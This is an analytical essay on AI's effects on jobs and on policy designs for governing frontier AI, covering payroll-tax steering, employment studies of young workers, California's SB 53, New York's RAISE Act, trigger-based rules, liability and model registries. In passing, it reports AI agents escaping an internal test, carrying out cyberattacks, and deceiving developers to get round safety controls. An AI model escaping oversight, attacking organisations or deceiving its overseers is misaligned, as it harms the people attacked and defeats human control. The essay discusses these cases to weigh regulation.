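In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson argue that new technology does not raise wages automatically. Real wages in Britain barely grew during the first decades of the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages rose later because new industries created tasks that needed people, and because workers gained political rights and formed unions. They object most to "so-so automation", which replaces workers without making production much cheaper, such as supermarket self-checkout, where customers do the cashier's work.

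Brynjolfsson's essay "The Turing Trap" (2022) is named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. Brynjolfsson argues that engineers who try to make machines imitate people end up building substitutes for them, and that workers lose their bargaining power when a machine can replace them. He imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automated every job of the time. Nobody would have needed to work, but people would still have used clay pots and horse-drawn carts, and they would have had no vaccines. Living standards have improved since then mostly because people learned to make and do new things.

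An alternative to steering AI is to let companies build whatever is most productive, then tax the winners and compensate the losers. In "Steering Technological Progress", Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find that there would be no reason to steer if redistribution cost nothing. They see a case for steering when taxes discourage work and investment, when officials can't identify the losers, or when politicians refuse to compensate them.

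Suppose one kind of AI would bring its owners $120 billion a year and cost workers $20 billion, while another would bring owners $40 billion and workers $30 billion. The first kind produces $30 billion more in total, but a government would have to get $50 billion to workers to make them as well off as they would be under the second. If 80 cents of every tax dollar reaches workers, owners pay $62.5 billion and keep $57.5 billion. That is more than the $40 billion they would get from the second kind, so taxing them is better than steering AI towards it. If only 50 cents reaches workers, owners pay $100 billion and keep $20 billion, so steering is better. The two policies are equally good at about 63 cents.

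The argument from politics is weaker than the argument from waste. Steering towards the second kind of AI would leave the owners $80 billion worse off than the first kind would without a tax. If they are powerful enough to block a tax of that size, they will probably fight the steering too. Steering might still be easier to pass than a tax, because its cost is products that nobody built, but that also makes the policy harder for voters to judge.

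Acemoglu signed the July statement only after helping to revise it. In a passage quoted on Smith's blog, Noahpinion, Acemoglu says that the organisers approached him and that he did not feel he could sign "the initial version". He says he has been calling for steering for over a decade, but he does not say which words he changed. Smith guesses that they were the ones about steering. Brynjolfsson had argued for AI that complements people since at least 2022, so he may not have needed persuading.

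### Taxes and research already push AI

A government that wanted to steer AI could tax wages less or machines more. It could fund research into tools for nurses or electricians, or buy public hospitals software that leaves decisions to staff. It could also restrict some uses. California's legislature twice passed bills to require a trained person on board heavy driverless trucks, and Governor Newsom vetoed both.

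American taxes already favour machines. An employer that pays a salary of $80,000 also owes $6,120 in payroll tax, while a software subscription at the same price carries none, so a company might choose the software even if it did the job slightly worse. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25%, while the rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. In their model, setting both rates at the best levels would raise employment by about 4%.

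Many economists defend low taxes on capital because investment makes workers more productive and so raises wages over time. The estimates also come from a leading advocate of steering, and they depend on how one measures the tax on an investment. But employers do pay payroll tax on wages, and reducing it would mainly discourage so-so automation, where a few percentage points can decide whether a machine is worth buying. No plausible tax cut would save the job of someone an AI agent can replace for a tenth of the wage.

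Research money has also pushed technology towards replacing people. In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. The Pentagon's research agency then held prize contests for driverless vehicles, and many of the competitors went on to build the commercial industry. Congress had good reasons to keep soldiers out of danger, but it still influenced which technology was developed.

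This is a good argument against the view that governments are neutral now, but it does not show that officials could choose a better direction. Correcting a tax that favours machines takes much less foresight than picking the laboratory that will invent something good for workers.

### Smith and Cochrane on who would steer

Smith thinks that foresight is impossible. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765, so he could not have known whether his engine would create more jobs than it destroyed. AI experts have made bad predictions too. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within about five years. According to Noahpinion, hiring and salaries boomed instead, because AI complemented radiologists' skills. Ageing patients and a growing number of scans probably helped as well.

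Smith also complains that Acemoglu and Johnson never say who would do the steering. He pictures "mandarins in a room" assessing technologies that do not exist yet, and says their rewards and punishments would be close to random and would make investment riskier. He adds that Acemoglu's forecasts are no better than the engineers', and that many later studies contradicted a paper in which Acemoglu claimed that companies that buy robots hire fewer workers. Smith misdescribes the research. Acemoglu's best-known paper on robots compared local areas in the United States, not companies. In a study of French manufacturers, Acemoglu and his co-authors found that firms that bought robots hired more people, but their competitors shrank so much that employment in the industry fell.

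Both of Smith's objections are strong against a committee that picks research projects but much weaker against a lower payroll tax, which requires no committee and no forecast about any particular invention.

Cochrane expects steering to protect people who already have good incomes. In the interview with the Cato Institute, he said governments mostly slow progress "in order to protect somebody or other", usually somebody powerful. Taxi drivers want protection from Uber, and Uber drivers will want protection from Waymo's driverless cars. Bourne added that much of long-run productivity growth comes from replacing labour, so a government that steered AI away from that might leave everyone poorer.

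Cochrane granted some exceptions. He called the government's advance orders for mRNA vaccines "a great one" when Bourne mentioned them, and he thinks government has done well at some basic research. The vaccine orders worked partly because officials could say exactly what they wanted and test whether they had received it, but a contract for "AI that complements workers" would be much harder to write.

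### Two research paths

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans argues that governments should sometimes back the leading technology, even a harmful one. He bases this on a model in which two designs, A and B, compete for scientists and customers. Each design suits some industries better than others. Either may harm people outside the companies that use it, and, as in his other model, people learn whether it does only once it is in use.

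Suppose each successful round of research adds 100 to a design's value, and a harmful design does 125 in damage regardless of its value. Scientists have succeeded once with design A and not yet with design B. Every industry adopts A, which turns out to be harmful, so its damage now exceeds its value.

A second success would raise A's value to 200, or 75 after subtracting the damage. A first success with B would bring 100, minus the chance that B is harmful too. If that chance is 10%, B is worth 87.5 on average and should get most of the research. If it is 30%, B is worth only 62.5, and most of the scientists should work on A, even though everyone knows it is harmful. In general, A should get more than half the research if

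μ > (δ − Δ)/δ

where μ is the chance that B is harmful, δ is the damage and Δ is the gain from one success. In the example, the dividing line is 20%. The regulator should still leave some scientists on B, because the first few on any path add more than the last few.

Gans argues that, even without any harm, too many scientists in a market join the leading research path, because each looks at the average chance of success there and ignores how little one more person adds.

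He also ranks ways of dealing with a harmful design. A ban on research is the worst, since companies can keep using the harmful version while nobody improves it. A ban on use stops the damage, but companies have no reason to improve a product that nobody is allowed to buy. A tax equal to the damage is better, because it keeps the harmful version of A off the market and lets an improved one return.

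In practice, a government may be able to apply the tax only to damage that somebody has already proved. If B has a 20% chance of being harmful, its true value after one success is 75, but an untaxed buyer values it at 100. Under a liability law, the buyer knows that it may have to pay for damage later. It cannot pay more than the 100 that the technology earns, so it expects to pay 20 and values B at 80. This is close to the true value, so in the model liability never does worse than the tax and sometimes does better.

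These results depend on the size of the damage. If the damage were more than 200, even a second success would not make A worth using, and a ban would look much better. If it grew in proportion to the technology's abilities, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's main case, further research could not make the benefits outgrow the damage. Gans also assumes that scientists can easily change paths, that laboratories cannot discover the harm beforehand, that companies can stop using a harmful technology, and that courts can make both its developers and its users pay.

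Job losses fit this model badly. More capable AI can probably replace more people, so the damage may grow as AI improves. Liability would not help a graduate who wasn't hired, because it is generally legal to choose software over an applicant. Gans's argument for liability is more useful for AI that damages strangers' property than for AI that takes over people's work.

### What has happened to jobs so far

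The best-known American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations, compared with 15% lower a year earlier.

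Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. Employers were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

The researchers also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model, but did not follow that pattern where people mostly work alongside it. Among workers over 40, working alongside the model was associated with rising employment. In more recent data, the decline among young workers holds up well, but the benefits of working alongside AI look mixed. This supports Acemoglu's belief that the direction of AI matters. But people use the same models in both ways, so a government might have to influence employers more than inventors.

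Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the decline. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and accounting for this shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to nine. Poor schooling during the pandemic might explain the difference, but so might AI, if it is best at what people learn from textbooks. Exposed jobs also boomed in 2020, and almost half of their relative decline since then only reversed that boom. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data, but about two points in a large census survey, where it could have been zero. The payroll sample contains too many large companies to represent the whole economy.

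The study rules out some simple explanations. The gap remains when technology companies or computer jobs are excluded, and it is about as large after accounting for rising interest rates. Cochrane called the evidence "anecdotal", but it comes from payroll records for millions of people. Cochrane also suggested that many graduates had chosen useless degrees, though a similar gap appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree.

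Smith points out that the share of people aged 20 to 24 who have a job is about the same as before ChatGPT. This is compatible with the payroll data, in which total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 2%. Official employment rates can rule out mass unemployment, but they can't show whether young people have lost access to particular careers, because someone who trained to write software and now works in a warehouse counts as employed.

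Studies that compare companies often find better outcomes for workers. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched AI spending with employment records at 21,559 American firms. The heaviest spenders increased their staff by about 10% after adopting AI and their entry-level staff by 12%, while light users saw no significant change. But Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* notes that many of these firms were start-ups, which expect to grow anyway, and that even the heavy spenders paid an average of only $33.67 per employee a month, about the price of a chatbot subscription and far less than the cost of replacing a department.

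Data from the payroll firm Gusto show more hiring at very small businesses that adopted AI, but no change at those with ten or more employees, according to Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026). In Europe, companies using AI on a large scale were 4% more likely to be hiring, according to a post on the European Central Bank's blog (Tom's Hardware). Neither result shows that AI caused the hiring, because a business with plenty of customers has more reason to recruit and more money to spend on software.

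*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a November study of companies that adopted an AI coding assistant, tried to separate the two. Adopters had already been growing faster than other companies before the tool was launched. Once the researchers allowed for this, they found that adoption led companies to hire fewer early-career workers from outside, with no increase in departures. This is stronger evidence about cause than the payroll study offers, and the two studies agree about hiring. But the newer study covers one kind of tool, mostly at large employers, and cannot show whether the people those employers turned away found similar work elsewhere. Companies that grow with AI may also take business from rivals, as the French robot buyers did, so adding up the adopters' hiring would overstate the number of new jobs.

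Other research casts doubt on AI as the cause. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a Danish study that linked workers' use of chatbots to official records and found no effect on their earnings or hours. It also cites evidence that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The Danish study covers workers who kept their jobs, so it provides little evidence about Americans who were never hired, but the timing of the fall in advertisements is hard to attribute to AI alone.

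The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) adds that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI heavily, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% smaller than usual.

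The 1.5 million figure is the gap between the actual number of jobs and the number projected from past growth. Job growth only about two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower than before the pandemic would produce a gap that large. The report's researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Gina Raimondo, one of RAISE US's founders, signed the July statement. The report adds to the evidence that employers are hiring fewer office workers, but it doesn't show how many of the missing jobs are due to AI.

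### How steering goes wrong

A government that acts on a wrong forecast can do lasting damage. If health officials had believed Hinton's forecast in 2016 and closed training places for radiologists, hospitals would now be short of radiologists, who take about a decade to train. Officials could make a similar mistake with today's employment data if they blamed AI for a slump caused by interest rates.

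Governments can also choose a bad target. Suppose Congress gave a tax credit to AI products that people mostly use as assistants. A developer could qualify by adding a button for a person to approve each answer, without changing who gets hired. Officials would also need someone to classify how people use each product. Claude classifies the uses in Anthropic's data, which is reasonable for research, but it would be strange to let Claude's classifications decide whether Anthropic gets public money.

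Large government orders can lock in a design, as the US Navy's submarine orders did with light-water reactors. If public hospitals built their records around one company's AI assistant, every later supplier's product would have to work with that assistant, even if a different kind of tool would help nurses more.

Governments have often protected existing incomes in the way Cochrane worries about. New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1949, officially for safety, and the ban is still in place. Rules that make it harder to dismiss staff would be especially unsuitable now, because most of the young people missing from exposed occupations were never hired into them. Cochrane argues that employers who cannot easily fire people become reluctant to hire them, so such rules could make the problem worse.

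Finally, politicians may change the goal. Cochrane had praised advance orders for mRNA vaccines, but in August 2025 the US health department began cancelling almost $500 million of work on the technology. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. An office set up to buy AI that helps workers could receive similar instructions.

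| Failure | What would reveal it | Could a government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast | Pay and vacancies rise in jobs that officials expected to disappear | Quickly for a tax rate, slowly for lost training places |
| Badly chosen target | Companies pass the test, but their hiring and wages do not change | Yes, though companies that profit from the test will defend it |
| Lock-in | Other designs do better abroad or in trials but cannot win orders | Only at great expense once other systems depend on the design |
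| Protection of people already employed | Existing staff stay, while prices rise and newcomers cannot get in | Easily in law, but not in politics |
| Political control of the goal | The criteria change after an election, or officials stop publishing them | The next government can restore the goal, but not always the research teams |

A lower payroll tax avoids most of these failures because officials do not have to choose a product or an industry. But it would do little where AI is far cheaper than a person, and the government would have to replace the lost revenue. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would create jobs directly instead of trying to steer the technology. According to Irwin and Brown, he wants to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on work in care, education and public services. This would not require officials to predict what the next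 model can do, but Congress would have to tax the gains, and Korinek and Stiglitz feared that politicians would refuse to do so.

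## Can rules avoid being too early, too slow or captured?

Officials in Washington improvised controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 because Congress had given them no better option. European companies are still waiting for the technical standards that a 2024 law depends on. Legal scholars and state officials have proposed several ways to avoid both problems. No proposal fully answers all three complaints that AI rules are too early, too slow or captured, but the proposals have different weaknesses, so a government could combine them.

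### Building the agency before the rules

Winter and Bullock call their approach "radical optionality". A government would avoid heavy regulation for now, and meanwhile acquire the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well if it ever has to. They make four assumptions:

1. AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did may arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to gain its benefits and limit its risks.
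3. A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. The institutions for that oversight take years to build.

McAfee could accept most of the list. The last assumption matters most, because a government that could build a competent agency in a month would have no reason to start early. Recent evidence for that assumption is mixed. Federal officials wrote their voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models in about two months, but they already had a testing unit to draw on, and outsiders can't judge the framework because it is secret.

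Under Winter and Bullock's plan, frontier developers would send sensitive test results to a federal agency in confidence and publish the rest. Independent auditors would check whether companies followed their own safety plans. Employees could report serious dangers to the government even if their employer had broken no law. The government would also help labs protect model weights from foreign spies, and hire more experts than it currently needs. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock say a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

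Such measures are hard to criticise as too early, since they restrict almost nobody and a government can easily drop them. But Winter and Bullock also want governments to spend almost without limit on them, arguing that even a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the money. That reasoning would justify nearly any programme, so it doesn't help a budget office choose between programmes.

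An agency may also look for reasons to use its powers. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this risk but answer that elected politicians can supervise the agency and that collecting reports gives officials no power to block anything. They left wider emergency powers out of their plan, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Two months after they published the essay, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off two models, even though no new AI agency existed. Evidently, denying a government information doesn't stop it from intervening. But the episode also weakens their case for relying on the White House to supervise an agency, because senior members of the administration were improvising.

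The agency's dependence on the labs is harder to fix. Winter and Bullock note that companies can pay experts many times a government salary. They suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector specialists for officials to call on in an emergency, but some of those specialists would probably work for the company that caused it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out California's AI disclosure law, illustrates how small the pool of experts is. Before publication, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, and another writer had joined the state office that receives the companies' incident reports. These moves don't show that anyone slanted the report. Banning them would protect against capture but make a badly paid government job even less attractive.

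### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe how they decide whether a model is dangerous, how they use outside testers and how they protect unreleased weights, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single event could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

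Large developers also publish their risk assessments with each new model. Every three months they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Reporting on internal use matters because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test.

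New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses much the same thresholds and also requires published safety plans. Illinois has a similar law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is forming around this kind of rule. The next table compares the two laws with what a panel of four experts recommended to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in November 2026. Details of the recommendations come from CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

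| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | California's November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Needs new legislation |
| Who sets the safety standards | Each developer | Each developer | The state |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| Who checks compliance | Nobody routinely, though the attorney general can sue | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Auditors with a state licence |
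| Power to stop a model | None | None | Officials could order an emergency shutdown |

So far these laws have revealed little. New York's has not yet taken effect. In California, companies have published safety plans, but the leading companies were already doing so voluntarily. The state will not release even anonymised summaries of incident reports until 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

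The law may not have required a report on the attack on Hugging Face, the worst known incident of 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that developers have to report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, which would exclude the attack. National Law Review's summary lists another category, in which a model deceives its developer to get round safety controls, so lawyers could dispute whether the attack had to be reported. In a September order, Newsom asked for a definition that clearly covers such attacks (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

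Critics can fairly say that the drafters wrote this definition too early, since they guessed wrong about which incidents would matter. But the mistake became apparent within nine months of the law taking effect, and the legislature could correct it in 2027, whereas the federal email law has gone uncorrected for four decades.

Verification is a more serious weakness. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that the state would have to learn of violations from journalists, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions. A company also has some reason to write a vague plan, because the state can penalise it for breaking a promise but not for promising little. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large. However, a company that makes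 a material change to its plan must publish its reasons within 30 days, so it can't weaken the plan quietly.

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says an audit may reduce a company's legal liability, which gives companies a reason to seek an audit and to prefer a lenient one. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The November panel suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies, which would remove much of that pressure if the officials remained independent.

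Reason Foundation defends SB 53's narrowness because it leaves developers free to experiment. The panel's proposals would end some of that freedom only 14 months after Newsom signed the law. This looks like the growth in reporting duties that Andrew Ng predicted. But AI agents attacked several organisations during those months, and voters would probably have demanded stronger rules even without SB 53.

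### Rules that wait for a trigger

Winter and Bullock also recommend "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. For example, a law could require that once a model can break into a well-defended company network unaided, its developer guard the weights more closely and pass an outside audit before releasing it. If AI never reaches that level, the law imposes almost no burden. Legislators can pass it without knowing when, or whether, AI will gain that ability.

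A trigger based on what a model can do should also last longer than one based on cost. Winter and Bullock say that the $100 million cutoff in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have been obsolete within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its leading system. They would let an agency update such definitions. Under SB 53, by contrast, a state department recommends new definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

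Someone has to choose which dangerous ability to test for and run the test. Under SB 53, each developer describes its own thresholds and tests its own models against them. The developer knows the model best, but would lose money if the model crossed a threshold. The June 2026 federal order leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, whose classified test is hard to cheat but also hard to challenge. California's panel proposed that the state set the standards, licensed auditors turn them into tests, and regulators see the full findings. This is the best of the three arrangements if the auditors don't depend on the labs for their income.

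Even a test run honestly makes mistakes. If 10 out of 100 models have the dangerous ability and the test is right nine times in ten, it will catch nine of the dangerous models and miss one. It will also flag nine of the 90 safe models, so half of the models it flags will be harmless. A rule that bans a model on one result will therefore do a lot of needless damage, much more than a rule that starts a closer inspection.

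The trigger also must be below the level that worries people. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it will roughly triple in six months. A government that needs six months to bring a rule into force should set the trigger at about a third of the dangerous level. Some models at that level will be safe, so critics will call the rule premature, but with a trigger at the dangerous level, the rule would take effect too late.

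UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model before they could order a shutdown. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger passed, and investigate afterwards. Anthropic had none of these published protections in June. The power would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, and waiting until a catastrophe is imminent may be too late if the AI system can copy itself to other computers.

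In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports the plan but notes that none of it is law yet and that a company could challenge it in court. He thinks AI systems might be able to do essentially all of the work of building their successors as early as summer 2027. If he is right, even a legislature that starts on 7 December has only a few months to act before then. The plan would let the state cap the computing power a company uses for such work.

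### Laws that expire

A law with a sunset clause lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. That makes an early mistake easier to reverse. In Pindyck's pollution example, being able to cancel a policy cheaply was enough to make early action worthwhile.

Two American laws suggest that legislators don't always use an expiry date to weigh the evidence. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and it let the ban lapse in 2004 while researchers were still arguing about its effects. It also attached expiry dates to some surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, made most of those powers permanent in 2006, and kept extending the rest. The remaining powers lapsed in 2020 after politicians failed to agree on a renewal, although nobody had shown that the powers no longer worked.

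Expiry dates also force a law's supporters to win another vote to keep it. Callander expects the AI industry to grow more powerful, and to end an expiring law the industry only has to block the renewal vote. If established companies profit from the law, they will lobby to renew it, as Yandle's bootleggers would have. Companies may also put off spending on compliance if they think a law will soon lapse. Those that bet on a delay to Europe's high-risk rules saved money by waiting.

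The alternative is a compulsory review that leaves the law in force unless someone changes it. The Montreal Protocol on ozone worked this way. The better default depends on what the law allows officials to do. An emergency power to switch off models should lapse unless legislators renew it, because the greater danger is that officials will abuse it. A duty to report incidents should continue, because officials can do little harm with it and a gap in the records would make later decisions worse.

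### Courts and existing law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that governments seldom need special laws for new technology. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then legislate. The Catholic Church praised the printing press as a "divine art", then began to worry about what people might print. Comic books, films and video games all caused similar alarm. The laws that follow often favour large companies. Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that made social media platforms check users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

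Dickinson would rely on the law that already covers everyone, including contract, fraud, criminal and tort law, which lets people sue over injuries and other wrongs. A judge who decides whether a chatbot has defamed someone does not have to predict where AI is going. Over many cases, judges work out how old principles apply to new facts. Dickinson accepts that legislators must sometimes change the law, but wants such changes to be "rare, modest, and general".

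Courts are unlikely to act too early, because they usually wait for someone to suffer harm. They are also harder to lobby than legislatures. Large companies still have advantages in court, since they can afford better lawyers and can settle a case that might set an unwelcome precedent.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a useful test of Dickinson's view when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. He sued about four months after the company disclosed the attacks, and no legislature had passed a new law on them in that time. But the case has only begun, and courts often take years to reach a final ruling.

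The economic argument for liability is that a company which must pay for the harm it causes will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. No regulator has to work out which precautions those are. Gans's model of competing research paths supports liability for a similar reason. Winter and Bullock, who want more government capacity than Dickinson does, agree that the threat of lawsuits is one of the main reasons AI companies are careful.

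The argument fails when a company can't pay for the harm, or when victims can't prove who caused it. A company's expected payment is

p × q × (H or W, whichever is smaller)

where p is the chance of the harm, q is the chance that the victims find the company and win, H is the size of the harm, and W is everything the company can pay, including its insurance. Society's expected loss is simply p × H.

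Suppose there is a 1% chance of a cyberattack that would do $100 billion in damage. The developer could pay at most $10 billion, and victims have a 50% chance of winning in court. Society's expected loss is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million. It has no financial reason to spend $60 million on a precaution that would prevent the attack, even though the precaution would save society an expected $1 billion. If the harm were $10 million, which the developer could easily pay, it would bear half the expected loss, and courts could make it bear all of it by doubling the damages.

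Compulsory insurance would help with larger harms by raising W, and an insurer might insist on testing the model. But no insurer could cover a disaster that killed most of the people who might sue. Liability therefore works well for ordinary accidents but poorly for the extreme risks that worry the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier".

### Registries and private regulators

A victim also has to know whom to sue. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University and a member of California's November panel, gives an example in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). Someone tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online. The agent might hire people, sign contracts with suppliers and set prices without supervision. If it cheated a supplier, the supplier might have no way to find the person who gave it the task.

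Businesses have long had to register a name and an address where people can serve legal papers. Hadfield wants governments to require the same of AI agents, so that each one can be traced to a person or company responsible for it. Registration would also be necessary if agents one day held assets and answered lawsuits themselves, as corporations do. Hadfield's proposal fills a gap in Dickinson's argument, because plaintiffs can't use general principles of law if they don't know whom to sue.

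Hadfield thinks ordinary legal methods will fail for frontier models as well. A car regulator can buy a car, crash it and use published physics to interpret the result. Nobody has a comparable science for predicting what a large AI model will do, and the people who know most about these models have signed confidentiality agreements. In 2023 she and two co-authors proposed a national registry of the most capable models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, about each model's size, its training data, the tests they had run and the dangers they knew of, but they would not have to meet any safety standard.

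Business customers would have to check that a model was on the register before using it, as an employer checks that a worker may legally work. Officials could then stop most commercial use of a model by suspending its registration. That would be much faster than a lawsuit, but it would turn a reporting duty into a licence, and an official could use the power to punish a company. The law would need to state the grounds for suspension and let a court review any suspension.

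Hadfield proposes a market of private regulators to write detailed safety rules, an idea she developed with Jack Clark of Anthropic. The government would set the result it wanted, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed private firms would work out how to test for that and compete for AI developers as customers. Every developer would have to use one. The government would check the firms' results and could take away the licence of any firm that failed.

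This answers the charge of slowness fairly well, because a private firm can rewrite a test in a week and raise money from investors to pay engineers. It is less clear whether it would reduce capture. Hadfield argues that a firm wouldn't risk its licence, and therefore its whole business, to please one customer. But before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. Those agencies also had official recognition to lose. The government would have to notice lenient testing before a disaster exposed it, which takes some of the expertise it hoped to hire from outside.

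If officials assigned each developer a private regulator, as California's panel suggested for auditors, developers could not choose a lenient one. But the regulators would then have less reason to compete, and Hadfield relies on competition to produce better tests.

### Making society harder to damage

Some defences do not depend on controlling AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they want society to be able to withstand misuse and accidents. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer whether an AI agent, a criminal or a flood caused the failure.

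Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will transform society, but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than models improve. They criticise both those who think superintelligence will sweep institutions aside and those who want to keep institutions as they are. Even if AI finds promising drugs much faster, patients will still wait years for clinical trials, so Kapoor and colleagues would look for ways to make the trials quicker without making them less safe.

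Hadfield rejects the idea that AI is a "normal technology" that governments can regulate by normal legal methods. The phrase comes from an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) also counts electricity and the internet as normal, so the phrase doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small. Both sides want institutions to change, but Hadfield would start with new legal machinery for models and agents, while Kapoor and colleagues put more emphasis on the hospitals, courts and workplaces that AI will affect.

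They mainly disagree about time. If institutions slow AI's effects, there may be years to reform those institutions. Kapoor and colleagues have tested whether AI agents can do open-ended research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models. But slow adoption, which Cochrane also expects, does not protect against a cyberattack.

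Spending on resilience is rarely premature, since most of it would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. It can be slow, because replacing old software in thousands of hospitals takes longer than passing a law. It can also enrich the companies that create the danger, if governments buy defensive AI from the developers whose models criminals use. It would not protect anyone from an AI system capable of overpowering every defence.

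### How much evidence is enough?

Most of these designs would produce evidence as well as use it, which matters because people disagree about how much proof a government should have before it acts. In 2024 Bommasani and others called for AI policy based on science and evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took a similar approach, but it counted historical analysis, modelling and simulations as evidence, along with observed effects, so by its definition a government does not have to wait for a disaster before acting.

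Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding evidence can cause delay. They agree that evidence is irreplaceable, but object to a standard so high that governments neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure. They note that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s also called for more evidence to put off regulation. The industry-funded research on leaded petrol supports their point. They set out 15 goals for rules that would help people discover and study AI's risks, and want governments to pursue those first.

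Their warning doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling. An AI start-up may sincerely doubt that a costly rule would help, and sometimes it will be right. Governments should require more proof for costlier rules. Suppose a possible harm would cost $10 billion. A reporting duty costs $5 million and would prevent 1% of it, while a licensing regime costs $2 billion and would prevent 40%. The reporting duty is worthwhile if the harm has more than a 5% chance of being real, but licensing is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%. Someone who puts the chance at 20% should support the first and oppose the second.

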